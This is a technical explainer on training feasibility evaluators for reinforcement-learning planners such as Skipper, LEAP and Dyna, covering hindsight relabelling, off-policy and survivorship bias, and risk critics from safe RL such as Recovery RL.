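Zhao points out that when states are continuous, the agent may never match a target exactly. DreamerV2, the video-game agent from the first section, has this problem and no ready-made test for a match. Part of its internal state is random and rarely repeats because it has so many possible values, so the team compared only the deterministic part, a long list of numbers.

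The obvious test accepts any state within a fixed straight-line distance of the target. It worked badly because the numbers have different scales. The team used the *Mahalanobis distance* instead, which measures a difference relative to how much the numbers usually vary:

d(x, y) = √[(x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y)]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. If one number typically varies by 10 and another, independently, by 0.1, a difference of 1 adds a distance of 0.1 in the first and 10 in the second.

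The team attached the current state to both the next state and the target, then compared the pairs (current, next) and (current, target), using a covariance estimated from such pairs and updated during training. The current state is the same in both pairs, but including it changes the scale. In effect, the formula measures the difference relative to how much the next state usually varies once the current state is known. If a ball crosses the whole screen during a game but moves only slightly between frames, an error of a tenth of the screen is small relative to the ball's range over the game but huge relative to its usual movement between frames.

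Two internal states can look alike but require different behaviour, so the test also compares the agent's predictions of value, reward and discount, again in pairs and with Mahalanobis distances. The team warns against simply adding the agent's actions to the comparison, because an action is usually coded as a row of zeros with a single 1. The entries always add up to 1, which can make the covariance matrix impossible to invert.

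A test built this way inherits the agent's mistakes. If DreamerV2 represents two different situations with nearly the same numbers and makes the same predictions for both, h will treat them as the same situation. The numbers also change as the agent learns, so the evaluator has to keep adjusting to them.

The true distances between states in Atari games aren't known, so Zhao and colleagues compared the evaluator's estimates with the number of frames between states. If one state comes five frames after another, its distance should be about five. The estimates roughly matched the frame counts in both recorded play and imagined sequences. This is reassuring for recorded play but ambiguous for imagined sequences, because they can contain impossible states. The right distance to an impossible state is infinity, so if one appeared in the fifth imagined frame, an estimate of five would be wrong.

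## What the evaluator must be trained on

The update rule moves a nonexistent target's probability into the last bin only if the evaluator trains on that target. The replay buffer contains no such targets because it holds only states the agent has reached, yet the planner needs estimates for any target its generator produces. If the evaluator is a table, its initial estimate for an untrained target never changes. A neural network instead extrapolates from targets that look similar, so it may well rate a square in a nonexistent sixth column as reachable because it looks much like one in the fifth.

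More experience of the same kind doesn't close this gap, but choosing different targets can. Each training example combines a transition with a target. The transition has to be real because it records where a move led, but the program can choose any target that the attainment test h can check.

### Hindsight relabelling

Choosing a new target for old experience is called *hindsight relabelling*. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to solve a different problem. An agent that earns a reward only at its goal learns almost nothing until it gets there. In the paper's example, a hockey player's shot passes to the right of the net, but it still shows how to score in a net placed further to the right.

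"Hindsight Experience Replay" demonstrated relabelling on a row of n bits, each 0 or 1. Every action flips one bit, and the agent receives −1 per step until the row matches a randomly chosen target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so the agent practically never finds its target by chance and every reward it sees is −1. Relabelling replays each episode once with the original target and once with the row the agent ended on as the target, which makes the second copy a success. A standard deep Q-learning agent could solve the task only up to 13 bits, but with relabelling it easily solved 50.

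This works because the target affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. A transition recorded on the way to one target is therefore valid evidence about another, as long as the learning rule is off-policy. The program also needs a way to turn a state into a target that the state satisfies. On a grid, the target can be the state itself.

Andrychowicz and colleagues then compared ways of picking the substitute target, using a simulated robot arm that pushed a box, slid a puck or lifted an object. States from later in the same episode worked best, with four or eight substitutes per transition, and were the only choice that came close to solving the sliding task. States drawn at random from all of training worked worst. The researchers concluded that the most valuable targets are the ones the agent is about to achieve. Later states remain a standard choice. *Preliminary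 Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026), for example, uses only these in its formal description of hindsight relabelling.

That conclusion is about an agent learning to reach targets. An evaluator must also learn which targets the agent can't reach, and the worst choice in the robot experiments is useful for teaching it this.

### Four ways to choose the target

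Suppose an agent in SwordShieldMonster starts with nothing, picks up the sword on move 6 and the shield on move 12, and reaches the monster on move 18. The program samples the transition from move 8, when the agent holds only the sword, and must pair it with a target. Zhao and colleagues consider four sources for this target.

FUTURE picks a state from later in the same episode, here from moves 9 to 18. The agent reached all of these from move 8, so the evaluator learns quickly about nearby reachable targets, with almost no extra computation. However, it learns nothing about infeasible targets and can misjudge reachable ones that lie behind the agent. For example, the agent on move 8 could walk back to where it stood on move 7, but FUTURE supplies that target only if the agent returns there later in the episode.

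EPISODE picks any state from the same episode, earlier or later, which corrects the problem with walking back. It also supplies some temporarily infeasible targets, such as the empty-handed states from the first five moves. But these come only from classes the agent has already passed through in that episode, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that EPISODE alone can't handle temporarily infeasible targets. EPISODE also covers distant targets poorly when episodes are short. An agent that often steps in lava after five moves provides few examples of states fifteen moves apart, so its evaluator may reject distant targets that the agent could reach.

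PERTASK picks a target state from any stored episode of the same task, meaning the same arrangement of lava and items. For example, it can pair the transition from move 8, where the agent has only the sword, with a state from an older episode in which the agent had found the shield but not yet the sword. The agent can't drop the sword, so training on this pair teaches the evaluator that the target is out of reach.

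EPISODE cannot produce this pair because no single episode contains both one-item classes. A network might still infer the right answer from other pairs, such as those with empty-handed targets, but its training data would contain nothing to check that inference against.

PERTASK also supplies reachable targets from far beyond the current episode, which helps the evaluator judge distant targets. It adds little overhead, because the program can keep a separate index of states for each task into the existing replay buffer. However, it provides few nearby pairs and never provides nonexistent states.

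To train the evaluator on nonexistent states, the program has to use GENERATE, which gets a target from the agent's generator when a transition comes up for training. A generated target for move 8 might show the agent in a gap in the lava that doesn't exist on the real floor. The program applies the usual update rule to generated targets rather than labeling them infeasible. That label would often be wrong, since about 92% of this generator's proposals in SwordShieldMonster were reachable.

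GENERATE takes extra computation because the generator must run during training. Producing targets on demand saves storage and keeps them up to date as the generator changes. GENERATE also covers some temporarily infeasible targets, but only those the generator happens to propose. In an unfamiliar task the generator may propose others, and Zhao and colleagues expect PERTASK to prepare the evaluator better for that case. Unlike the other three, GENERATE needs no way of turning states into targets. An evaluator that only filters imagined moves, as in Dyna or a tree search, could in principle train on GENERATE alone.

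Data that helps an evaluator can make a generator worse. Zhao and colleagues also used relabelled transitions to train the generators for Skipper and LEAP, and a generator trained on pairs from EPISODE or PERTASK learns to propose states the agent can no longer reach. With FUTURE, it proposed such states much less often, although the rate never fell to zero. In the main experiments, they therefore trained the generator with FUTURE and the evaluator on a more varied mixture. Even with this more favourable choice, about 5% of the generator's proposals in SwordShieldMonster were temporarily infeasible.

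### Training on a model's own output

The idea behind GENERATE goes back to *Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts* (Talvitie, 2014), which studied a model that predicts a simple golf game one frame at a time, using each predicted frame as input for the next. To score, the agent must time its shot so that the ball crosses a pit while a sliding cover is in place. The model predicted each pixel from a patch of its neighbours seven pixels wide, but accurate prediction needed nine, so it sometimes put a stray black pixel beside the ball. Real frames never contained stray pixels, so the model had not learned what should follow one, and the next frames became increasingly garbled. An agent that planned with this model did no better than one that acted at random.

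Talvitie's remedy, *hallucinated replay*, replaces a real frame in the training data with one the model has predicted, and keeps the real next frame as the correct answer. The model still produced stray pixels, but it learned to remove them from the next frame. The agent then planned almost perfectly, even though the model's single-frame predictions were no more accurate than before.

Hallucinated replay repairs the generator itself, while GENERATE leaves the generator alone and trains a separate evaluator on its output. They also get their correct answers differently. Hallucinated replay matches a predicted frame with the frame that really came next, which makes sense only in a deterministic environment. If chance plays a part, the prediction may show a different but equally possible outcome, and the match teaches the model a false connection. GENERATE needs no such match, because the attainment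 test compares the generated target directly with states the agent really enters. (Relabelling with states from the same episode has its own bias in random environments, which the next section covers.)

In a later paper closer to the evaluator's problem, *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, Talvitie (2018) asked what reward a learned reward function should assign to a state that could never occur, and noted that the answer isn't obvious in advance. The correct distance is easier to specify, because the distance to an impossible state is infinite.

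In the 2014 experiments, Talvitie trained neural networks on real frames for 100 episodes and only then added predicted ones. The networks' accuracy dropped sharply because they had to adjust to a sudden change in their inputs. An evaluator's accuracy could drop in a similar way if GENERATE starts late or the generator changes quickly.

### Mixing the sources

Zhao and colleagues combined three of the four sources. Two thirds of the stored targets come from EPISODE and one third from PERTASK. Each time the program draws a transition for training, it has a one-in-four chance of replacing the stored target with a generated one. The resulting mix is 50% EPISODE, 25% PERTASK and 25% GENERATE.

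These percentages are a poor guide to how many infeasible targets the evaluator sees. If about 3% of generated targets don't exist, as in SwordShieldMonster, such targets make up about 0.75% of the training pairs. PERTASK supplies far more targets that are temporarily infeasible. If the stored states are spread evenly over the four classes, none of PERTASK's targets are closed off when the agent carries nothing, half are when it carries one item, and three quarters are when it carries both. That averages 44% of PERTASK's pairs, or about 11% of all training pairs.

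The number of updates is fixed, so giving either source a larger share means more updates on distant or impossible targets and fewer on nearby reachable ones, which planners depend on most. Skipper, for example, ignores links longer than eight steps. This is why EPISODE still makes up half the mixture.

The right balance also depends on the environment. RandDistShift has no temporarily infeasible states, so PERTASK is less useful there. Zhao and colleagues chose the three-way mixture as their default to avoid assuming any knowledge of the environment's structure. They compared it with only two alternatives, which combined EPISODE in equal parts with either GENERATE or PERTASK, so the default is better seen as a reasonable compromise than as a tuned optimum. For DreamerV2, which trains and plays in a single environment, they used only EPISODE and GENERATE, and their initial tests favoured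 a roughly equal mix.

### The eight experiments

The team ran eight sets of experiments. Six tested Skipper, LEAP and Dyna, each on both SwordShieldMonster and RandDistShift. The other two tested the evaluator on targets that cover several states, once on each grid.

In the main set-up, each run has its own 50 training tasks on 12 × 12 grids with a lava density of 0.4, and the program picks one task for each episode. The agent trains for 1.5 million interactions. Every curve shows the average and 95% confidence interval of 20 runs with different random seeds. Training episodes can start from any state that doesn't end the episode, including states where the agent already holds an item. This speeds up training, but it makes relabelling within one episode even less adequate.

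For each evaluation of Skipper and LEAP, the team also created 80 new tasks, 20 at each of four lava densities from 0.25 to 0.55. The new tasks have the same average lava density as the training tasks. In the SwordShieldMonster versions, the agent starts at the edge furthest from the monster, with neither the sword nor the shield. The team evaluated Dyna on the 50 training tasks.

The set-up had two exceptions. On SwordShieldMonster, LEAP used 8 × 8 grids because larger grids required longer chains of subgoals, and LEAP failed too often on them for useful comparisons. The experiments on multi-state targets used data from random walks because agents performed poorly when pursuing such targets.

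A 12 × 12 SwordShieldMonster grid has at most 576 states, 144 squares times four classes. The team calculated true distances by *dynamic programming*, which applies the evaluator's counting rule to every state repeatedly, averaging over the possible next states, until the distances stop changing. The error is the difference between the evaluator's average distance and the true distance, with long distances capped. For an infeasible target, the true distance is the cap, so the error is how much the evaluator underestimates the distance.

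### Estimation errors

Skipper already has its own estimator, which predicts discounts that the program can convert into distances. On SwordShieldMonster, the add-on evaluator with the default mixture made significantly smaller errors than Skipper's estimator on both permanently and temporarily infeasible targets. It was also more accurate on distant reachable targets, an improvement Zhao and colleagues credit to PERTASK.

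That comparison changes both the learning method and the training data, so it can't show how much the data contributed. Comparing the mixtures can, because all the mixtures were used to train the same kind of evaluator. Errors on nonexistent targets fell as GENERATE's share rose, and errors on temporarily infeasible targets fell as PERTASK's share rose. The default mixture's errors were between those of the two specialised mixtures. On RandDistShift, the mixture with the most GENERATE again had the smallest errors on nonexistent targets.

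In some experiments PERTASK also reduced errors on nonexistent targets, although it never supplies such targets. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the more varied data helped the network generalise.

The effect of GENERATE on reachable targets is harder to predict. It seemed to make the evaluator less accurate on them in Skipper, as the fixed budget would suggest, but it greatly improved accuracy in LEAP. On SwordShieldMonster, LEAP's most accurate estimates for reachable targets came from the mixture of EPISODE and GENERATE. The improvement may be partly because most generated targets are reachable, so GENERATE also adds variety among reachable targets. It is unclear why this benefit outweighed the effect of the fixed budget in LEAP but not in Skipper.

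The evidence on LEAP's infeasible targets is indirect because, as the evaluator improves, LEAP's search stops choosing chains that contain them, leaving too few to measure the error. The team instead measured the share of infeasible subgoals in the chosen chains. On SwordShieldMonster, the two mixtures with GENERATE had the fewest nonexistent subgoals, and the two with PERTASK had the fewest temporarily infeasible ones. This matches the pattern in Skipper, although a subgoal's presence in a chain also depends on the search. For Dyna, the team measured errors in the agent's value estimates, which don't directly show how accurate its evaluator was.

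The experiments with multi-state targets are simpler to interpret because the random walk never changes, so the true distances stay the same. Adding GENERATE and PERTASK reduced the errors for every kind of target on both grids. The evaluator therefore benefits from the wider choice of targets even when the policy is fixed and no planner uses its scores.

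## Problems of learning from another policy's data

Unlike the random walker in those last experiments, most agents change their policies, so the evaluator has to use records of earlier versions to estimate what the current agent can reach. Some mismatch remains even when the policy is frozen. An agent that takes a target as an input acts differently for each target, so relabelling a trajectory with a new target turns it into off-policy data, as *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) points out.

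### Old routes and new ones

Suppose an early version of the agent took ten steps to walk from square A to square B, two to reach a junction and eight on a detour. The present policy turns the other way at the junction and arrives in four steps. An evaluator that counts steps on recorded trips learns a distance of ten. Skipper limits links to eight steps, so it would drop the link from A to B even though the agent can now cover it in four.

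The bootstrapped update can find the shorter distance even if no recorded trip from A to B took four moves. One other trip is enough if it went from the junction to B in two moves, perhaps towards a different target. The first trip reached the junction from A in two moves, and the program draws each next action from the current policy, so the estimate for A becomes four.

The method has two limits. If the buffer does not contain the moves on the short branch, the evaluator has to extrapolate. Its estimate also lags behind the policy, because each change spreads back from the target one move per update.

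*C-Learning*, by Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, compared the two approaches. (The paper on time limits mentioned earlier has the same title and year but uses a different method.) The method trains a classifier to distinguish states that come later on the agent's path from states drawn at random. One version takes the later states from recorded trips and needs data from the present policy pursuing the same target. The other bootstraps from single transitions and has no such restriction. On a continuous grid world, the two versions predicted future states about equally well from the present policy's data, but the bootstrapped version did better when the data came from another policy.

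This problem largely doesn't affect an evaluator for Dyna, because for a given state and action, the chance that the next state passes the attainment test depends only on the environment.

### Estimates that run away

Researchers call the combination of bootstrapping, neural networks and off-policy data the *deadly triad*, because it can make estimates grow without limit.

A small example has two squares in a row, just before the target, and a network with a single weight, w. The network always estimates the distance to the target as w moves from the first square and 2w from the second, while the true distances are 2 and 1. If the program trains equally often on the moves from both squares, w settles at 1. The resulting estimates, 1 and 2, are in the wrong order but stable.

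Without the second square's move in the data, the only remaining update pulls w towards 1 + 2w, and every increase in w raises that target. With a step size of 0.1 and a starting value of 0, w passes 100 after 49 updates and 10,000 after 97.

A common remedy is a *target network*, a copy of the network that the program refreshes only occasionally. The copy supplies the target for each update, so the target stays fixed between refreshes. This often steadies training, but it doesn't remove the fault in the example. If w fully catches up with its target between refreshes, it goes from 0 to 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on.

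The evaluator's bounded histogram stops the growth, because a distance estimate can't exceed 16. But the same feedback can push the probability into the last bin, and the agent then rejects a target two steps away. This error is harder to notice than a distance of 10,000 on a small grid, because a histogram concentrated in the last bin is also the normal output for an unreachable target.

Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022) report a related failure in *USHER*, where they tried an existing method for estimating the probability density of the states an agent will reach. Each state the agent reached pushed the estimate up at that exact point, while only randomly drawn targets could push it down. The estimate grew without limit until a random target landed nearby, then crashed to zero and began to grow again. They fixed this by making the reached state and the random target coincide a fixed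 share of the time. The histogram can't fail in quite the same way because its values, unlike a density's, have an upper limit.

*C-Learning* proves that its bootstrapped rule converges when the estimates are stored in a table. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks, which is one reason to check an evaluator on small grids where a program can calculate the true distances.

### Lucky outcomes

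An agent can jump over a strip of lava, but only one jump in ten lands on square X, and the other nine end in the lava. FUTURE takes its targets from later in the same episode, so it pairs the jump with X only when the agent landed there. Every such pair is a success, so the evaluator learns that the jump always reaches X. EPISODE has the same fault unless the agent visited X before jumping.

Schramm and colleagues call this *survivorship bias*. In one of their simulations, a car trained with hindsight relabelling learned to run a red light. In another, a robot chose a short path that had a 75% chance of disabling it over a longer, safe one.

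Blier and Ollivier worked out when the bias arises in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (2021). They add one action to any finite environment, which moves the agent to a random state and freezes it there. With 100 states, this action reaches a given target 1% of the time. They prove that hindsight relabelling overestimates the action's value for every target, and in their experiments the agent learned to choose it every time. They also prove that relabelling is unbiased if each move has a fixed result and every target is reachable from every start. *GCHR* (2025) counts the guaranteed successes as an advantage of relabelling, and under those conditions they do no harm. But an evaluator's purpose is to identify unreachable targets, so the second condition rarely holds where one is useful.

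The simplest remedy is to choose targets without regard to what happened next. PERTASK does this by drawing targets from all stored episodes of the task. GENERATE also does this if the generator's input doesn't include the result of the move. Both methods can pair X with jumps that failed.

Mixing such targets with same-episode ones reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose that, of 2,000 jumps, half are each paired with the square where the agent landed, and half with a square drawn at random from twenty that include X. The first half gives about 100 pairs for X, all successes. The second gives about 50, of which 5 are successes. The evaluator then learns a success rate for X of 105/150, or 70%, when the true rate is 10%.

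Zhao and colleagues' default mixture takes half its targets from the same episode, so it would keep some of this bias wherever moves have random results. Their main experiments provide little evidence about the size of the effect, because SwordShieldMonster, as they describe it, has random layouts but deterministic moves.

Drawing every target independently would remove the bias, but in a large space the agent almost never reaches a randomly chosen target. Blier and Ollivier show that when movement is noisy in six dimensions, halving the tolerance for a match makes success about 64 times rarer. In their six-dimensional experiments, a learner without relabelling failed. Their method calculates the contribution of these rare successes instead of waiting for them. It is unbiased, but its updates are noisier than those of hindsight relabelling.

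Schramm and colleagues keep the relabelled targets and reweight them. In simplified notation, the weight of a training pair is

W = p / [αp + (1 − α)p′]

where p is the probability that relabelling picks this target, given the state and action, and p′ is the same probability once the next state is known. The fraction α is the share of targets drawn independently. For the jump to X, p is 0.1, and p′ is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure. With α = 0.5, a success gets a weight of 0.18 and a failure a weight of 2. Among 1,000 pairs for X, half from each source, there are 550 successes and 450 failures. Their weighted totals are 100 and 900, which restores the true rate of 10%.

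The program must also learn these probabilities, and the method needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update. But a simulated robot that threw a ball in unpredictable wind succeeded 75% of the time with this method, compared with 55% for ordinary relabelling. On three robot-arm tasks without randomness, the two methods did equally well. A physical wheeled robot reached 6 of 10 goals with the weights and 4 of 10 without them, but there were too few trials to tell the methods apart.

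*C-Learning* corrects the bias by training a classifier to tell true next states from random stored states. If state X follows one jump in ten and makes up 5% of all stored states, a classifier trained on equal numbers of each will give a jump paired with X a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.05), or two thirds, of being genuine. That is odds of 2 to 1, and multiplying these odds by X's 5% share of stored states gives the correct probability of 10%.

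The same analysis predicts that when ordinary Q-learning mixes random targets with the states that came next, the best share of random targets is (1 + γ)/2, or 95% with a discount of 0.9. This almost exactly matched the best share in an experiment, and shares far from it gave worse predictions than a uniform guess. The formula concerns discounted values, so it doesn't directly set the mixture for an evaluator that counts steps, but it suggests that the share of random targets should be tuned carefully when moves have random results.

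OGBench, a benchmark for agents that learn to reach goals from stored data, has a maze that tests for this kind of error. Holes in the maze transport the agent to a randomly chosen exit, and one exit is a dead end. *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) describes the maze as penalising "lucky" optimism.

### Actions missing from the data

The bootstrapped update depends on the action the current policy would take next. If the buffer has no example of that action in that state, the network has to extrapolate.

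For instance, earlier versions of an agent may have always gone straight through a doorway where the current policy turns left. The evaluator estimates that turning left puts a target two moves away, but a wall makes the real distance twelve. Updates then spread the error backward, giving the square before the doorway a distance of three, the one before that four, and so on. An agent that is still acting will soon turn left and record what happens, but a fixed dataset never gains that experience, so the error stays.

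A *pessimistic critic* is a value estimator that lowers its estimates where evidence is missing. One way to build it is to add a penalty during training that lowers the values of actions the policy favours but the data lack. Another is to train several networks and use the least favourable estimate, which for an evaluator is the longest distance. If three networks estimate that a target is 3, 4 and 12 moves away, the average is about 6 and Skipper would keep the link. With the pessimistic estimate of 12, Skipper would drop it. Dropping the link protects the agent if 12 is right, but the agent loses a good subgoal if 12 is wrong.

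Similar errors arise when a method joins pieces of different trips. One trip in SwordShieldMonster might reach a square without the sword, and another might leave the same square with it. A network that confuses the two states joins the trips into a route that doesn't exist. One of the comparison methods in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a conservative training objective to reduce overestimation from such joins.

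A third approach evaluates only the actions recorded in the data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses it for a critic that estimates the risk of an accident. The program weights the errors unequally, so that a state's value is closer to the risk of the safest recorded action than an ordinary average would be. If two recorded actions have risks of 0.2 and 0.8, an ordinary average gives 0.5, while giving the safer action nine times the weight gives 0.26.

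Restricting an agent to recorded actions can be dangerous. When every recorded action in a state leads to an accident, an untried action is the better choice, so Zhang and colleagues let their agent try one. A version that chose only among recorded actions was unsafe.

### Rejections that hide their own mistakes

If the evaluator wrongly accepts a proposal, the agent tries it and fails, and the buffer records the failure as evidence. A wrong rejection, like a falsely low value in Dyna, keeps the agent from trying the option, so the agent collects no outcome that could contradict it.

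Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if it grants bail. Its records therefore show when granting bail was a mistake but not when refusing it was, and a model trained on them has the same gap. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a learner driver who runs off several narrow roads, decides that narrow roads are dangerous and stops using them. Because the driver no longer tries narrow roads, that opinion won't change even if the driver's skill improves.

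An evaluator can learn that a target is reachable even if the agent never tried to reach it, using transitions in which the agent passed it on the way to somewhere else. GENERATE helps the evaluator use this evidence, because it pairs stored transitions with whatever targets the generator proposes, including those the planner has rejected. The bootstrapped update can then connect the recorded moves and correct the estimate.

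GENERATE can't help if the agent has never been near the target. For example, if the evaluator wrongly rejects every target in a room behind a narrow gap in the lava, the agent never enters that room. No stored transition ends there, and no stored state passes the attainment test for those targets. Each GENERATE update therefore moves more probability into the last bin, as it would for a room that doesn't exist, so further training reinforces the wrong rejection.

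Only new experience can separate the two cases. The random exploration that Zhao and colleagues suggest after a rejection may take the agent through the gap by chance, and starting training episodes in varied places may put it in the room directly. A more deliberate remedy is to accept a small random share of the proposals that the evaluator would reject. If that share is one in twenty, a target proposed 100 times gets about five attempts. Because the share is known, the program can count each attempt as twenty when it estimates how many rejections are wrong. Failed attempts do little harm in a simulation, but they may be unacceptable on a robot that could break something.

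The problem is milder in background planning. When Dyna discards an imagined move, the agent can still make that move in the real environment, and the result enters the buffer. The agent may make the move less often, though, because discarding the updates changes what it learns.

Zhao and colleagues report that Dyna's rejection rate stabilised as the generator and evaluator learned. A stable rate is a good sign for training, but an evaluator that kept making the same false rejections would also produce one, so its errors need to be checked separately.

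### When the agent's representation shifts

Some evaluators, such as the one for DreamerV2, take the agent's internal representations as input, and these change as the agent trains. Early in training, the agent might represent a doorway as (0.2, 0.9) and a corner as (0.7, 0.1). If it later represents the doorway as (0.7, 0.1), the evaluator would give the doorway the corner's distances, even though neither the environment nor the agent's behaviour had changed.

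If the attainment test uses the same numbers, the training labels also change. A pair of states that once passed the test may later fail it, even though both states show the same doorway.

The program can limit the damage from changes in the agent's encoder, the part that turns a scene into numbers, by storing raw observations and re-encoding them for each update. States and targets then use the same version of the representation. A slowly changing copy of the encoder would give the evaluator more time to correct its older estimates. An evaluator with its own encoder avoids the drift entirely, but it needs more computation and can only judge proposals that arrive as scenes. Freezing the agent also removes the problem, because its encoder stops changing.

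### Recovery RL

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning have studied a component much like the evaluator for years. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) gives an agent a *task policy* that pursues the reward and a *recovery policy* that steers away from danger. A learned *risk critic* scores each action the task policy proposes. If the risk exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

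The critic learns by bootstrapping from

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

where c is 1 if the state s breaks a safety rule and 0 otherwise, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is a discount for danger that lies further ahead. An episode ends when the agent breaks a rule. With γ = 1, Q is the probability of ever breaking one. That is the feasibility of a target made up of all the unsafe states, with no time limit. The filter works the other way round, though, because it blocks actions when this probability is high.

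The critic evaluates the task policy and the recovery policy together, because the task policy never acts without the filter and the critic learns from the combined system's actions. This makes its estimates partly circular. An action near a cliff may have a low risk only because the recovery policy will take over on the next move, and the critic's own scores determine when that happens.

An override also raises the question of which action to store. Suppose the task policy proposes moving right, towards a cliff, and the recovery policy moves the agent left to safety. The program records the experience twice:

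- For the critic and the recovery policy, it stores "left", because that action led to the next state.
- For the task policy, it stores "right", because that policy has to learn what happens when it proposes moving right.

If the critic's record listed the action as "right", the critic would learn that moving towards the cliff leads to safety, and might allow it next time. If the task policy's record listed "left", the task policy would learn nothing about its own proposal and could keep repeating it. When Thananjeyan and colleagues left out the task policy's record of its proposals, the agent rarely completed its task. A feasibility evaluator, like the critic, needs to learn from the action that the agent carried out.

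They tested the method on six simulated tasks, including mazes and lifting a block without toppling its neighbours, and on a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles. They scored each method by dividing its number of successes by its number of rule violations, after adding one to each. The method scored 2 to 20 times higher than earlier methods in simulation, and about 3 times higher on the robot, where they ran each algorithm three times. This ratio alone doesn't show whether a gain comes from more successes or fewer violations. In the block-lifting task, the version whose recovery policy planned with a learned model had both.

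The critic and the recovery policy first trained on stored examples of violations. In the block-lifting task, skipping this pretraining hurt performance much more than stopping their later updates, and 1,000 stored transitions worked well enough instead of the usual 20,000. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The critic had usually detected the danger by then, but either too late or when the recovery policy had no adequate response.

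### Risk under a poor policy

Risk, like feasibility, depends on the policy. For example, a corridor might be three squares long and one square wide, with lava on both sides. An agent that chooses among four directions at random has an even chance of stepping into lava on each move, so it has at most a one-in-eight chance of surviving three moves. A competent agent walks through safely. A critic trained on the random agent's behaviour would estimate that agent's risk correctly but greatly overestimate the competent agent's.

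Zhang and colleagues argue that Recovery RL's critic rates many manageable states as dangerous because the task policy hasn't learned to avoid anything when pretraining begins. The filter then keeps the agent out of those states, so the agent never collects the data that would correct the estimates.

They instead measure risk under the recovery policy, which learns to be as safe as possible. Ideally, the filter then blocks only *dead ends*, states from which no policy can avoid an accident. For example, a car is in a dead end if it's moving too fast to stop before a wall, but not if it has room to brake and a bad driver. They prove that, in a deterministic environment with a correct critic, a suitable threshold keeps the agent out of dead ends. They also prove that their filter permits at least as much exploration as one that measures risk under the task policy.

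The experiment closest to an add-on evaluator attached each pretrained filter to a policy that had learned separately, without safety rules. Each cell in this table gives the average reward and the violation rate, and the filtered columns add the share of steps that the filter overrode:

| Simulated task | No filter | Recovery RL filter | Dead-ends filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamicEnv | 17.4; 52% | 1.9; 0.4%; 67% | 18.8; 3.2%; 24% |
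| PointGoal1 | 12.6; 75% | 5.5; 12%; 55% | 10.6; 0%; 28% |
| CarGoal1 | 16.7; 73% | 0.1; 3.4%; 61% | 8.2; 2.8%; 33% |
| DoggoGoal1 | 17.0; 91% | 0.8; 0%; 99% | 13.3; 0.2%; 78% |

Both filters prevented most violations, but the Recovery RL filter took over so often that the agent collected little reward. The dead-ends filter preserved much more of the reward in all four tasks. It was slightly less safe in two of them, so some of the extra reward may come from its being more permissive.

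The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of policy. Zhang and colleagues describe Recovery RL's critic as measuring the task policy's risk, but Thananjeyan and colleagues say it measures the combined system's risk. The recovery policy should make the combined system safer than an untrained task policy, so the original design may overestimate risk less than the version in these tests. The two filters differ in how they treat actions missing from the data. When Zhang and colleagues changed only Recovery RL's training method, it became much less cautious, though it still intervened often.

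Early in training, an evaluator may correctly predict that the agent can't yet cross a narrow corridor. If the planner then rejects every target on the other side, the agent gets no practice at crossing and may never learn to do it. An evaluator that estimated what the best possible policy could reach would allow this practice, but it would also approve plans that the present agent can't carry out. A program that chooses what the agent should practise could use this more generous estimate, but a planner choosing its next move needs an estimate for the present policy.

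In *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023) train their risk critic on random behaviour because it explores widely and is easy to produce. They find that an agent can get stuck at the edge of the rejected zone, where the task policy repeatedly moves it towards the goal and the recovery policy moves it back. This can continue indefinitely, even after both policies have finished training.

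## Rejecting a proposal and what the agent does next

The agent must use the evaluator's probability to decide whether to use or discard the proposal. The simplest rule is a threshold. For example, Zhao and colleagues require Dyna's imagined next states to have at least a 5% chance of being one move away.

This rule is lenient on their grids. Each move has one fixed result, so the correct score is 1 for the state the move leads to and 0 for every other state. A perfect evaluator would therefore make the same decisions with a threshold of 5% or 95%. With an imperfect evaluator, a low threshold keeps real states whose scores are still well below 1, but it also accepts imaginary states whose scores aren't yet close enough to 0.

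The same rule can cause trouble when moves have random results. Suppose a step along a ledge succeeds 96% of the time and ends in lava the other 4%. A perfect evaluator gives the lava state a score of 0.04, so the program discards it. Dyna's imagined experience then contains only successes and overstates the value of the step.

Real evaluators do make errors, and any threshold trades one kind for the other. Take 1,000 proposals, of which 80 are infeasible, roughly the rate in SwordShieldMonster. Assume that the evaluator catches 90% of the infeasible proposals and wrongly rejects 5% of the feasible ones:

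| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 874 | 46 | 920 |
| Infeasible | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 882 | 118 | 1,000 |

The evaluator reduces the infeasible share from 8% of all proposals to 0.9% of the accepted ones, but it also rejects 46 good proposals, or 39% of everything rejected. This trade-off looks worse with a better generator. If only 10 of the 1,000 proposals were infeasible, the same evaluator would catch 9 of them and reject about 50 good ones.

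The harm from each error depends on the agent. In Dyna, a false rejection loses one imagined update, while a false acceptance can spread a false value. For a decision-time agent, a false rejection may remove the only route to the goal. Dyna could therefore probably tolerate a stricter threshold than 5% on a deterministic grid, although Zhao and colleagues report no results for other thresholds.

### Comparing many candidates

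A planner compares several accepted proposals and takes the one that looks best. Choosing this way, rather than at random, can cancel much of the filter's benefit.

Suppose the planner generates 20 candidates. Each has a 0.8% chance of being an infeasible proposal that gets past the evaluator, so at least one gets through about 15% of the time (1 − 0.992²⁰). The evaluator still helps a great deal, since without it the figure would be 81%. But if an infeasible candidate that gets through looks like a shortcut, the planner will choose it. The agent could then pursue an infeasible target in up to 15% of its plans, rather than the 0.9% implied by the table. With 100 candidates, the upper limit is 55%. A planner that generates more candidates therefore needs a more accurate evaluator to get the same protection.

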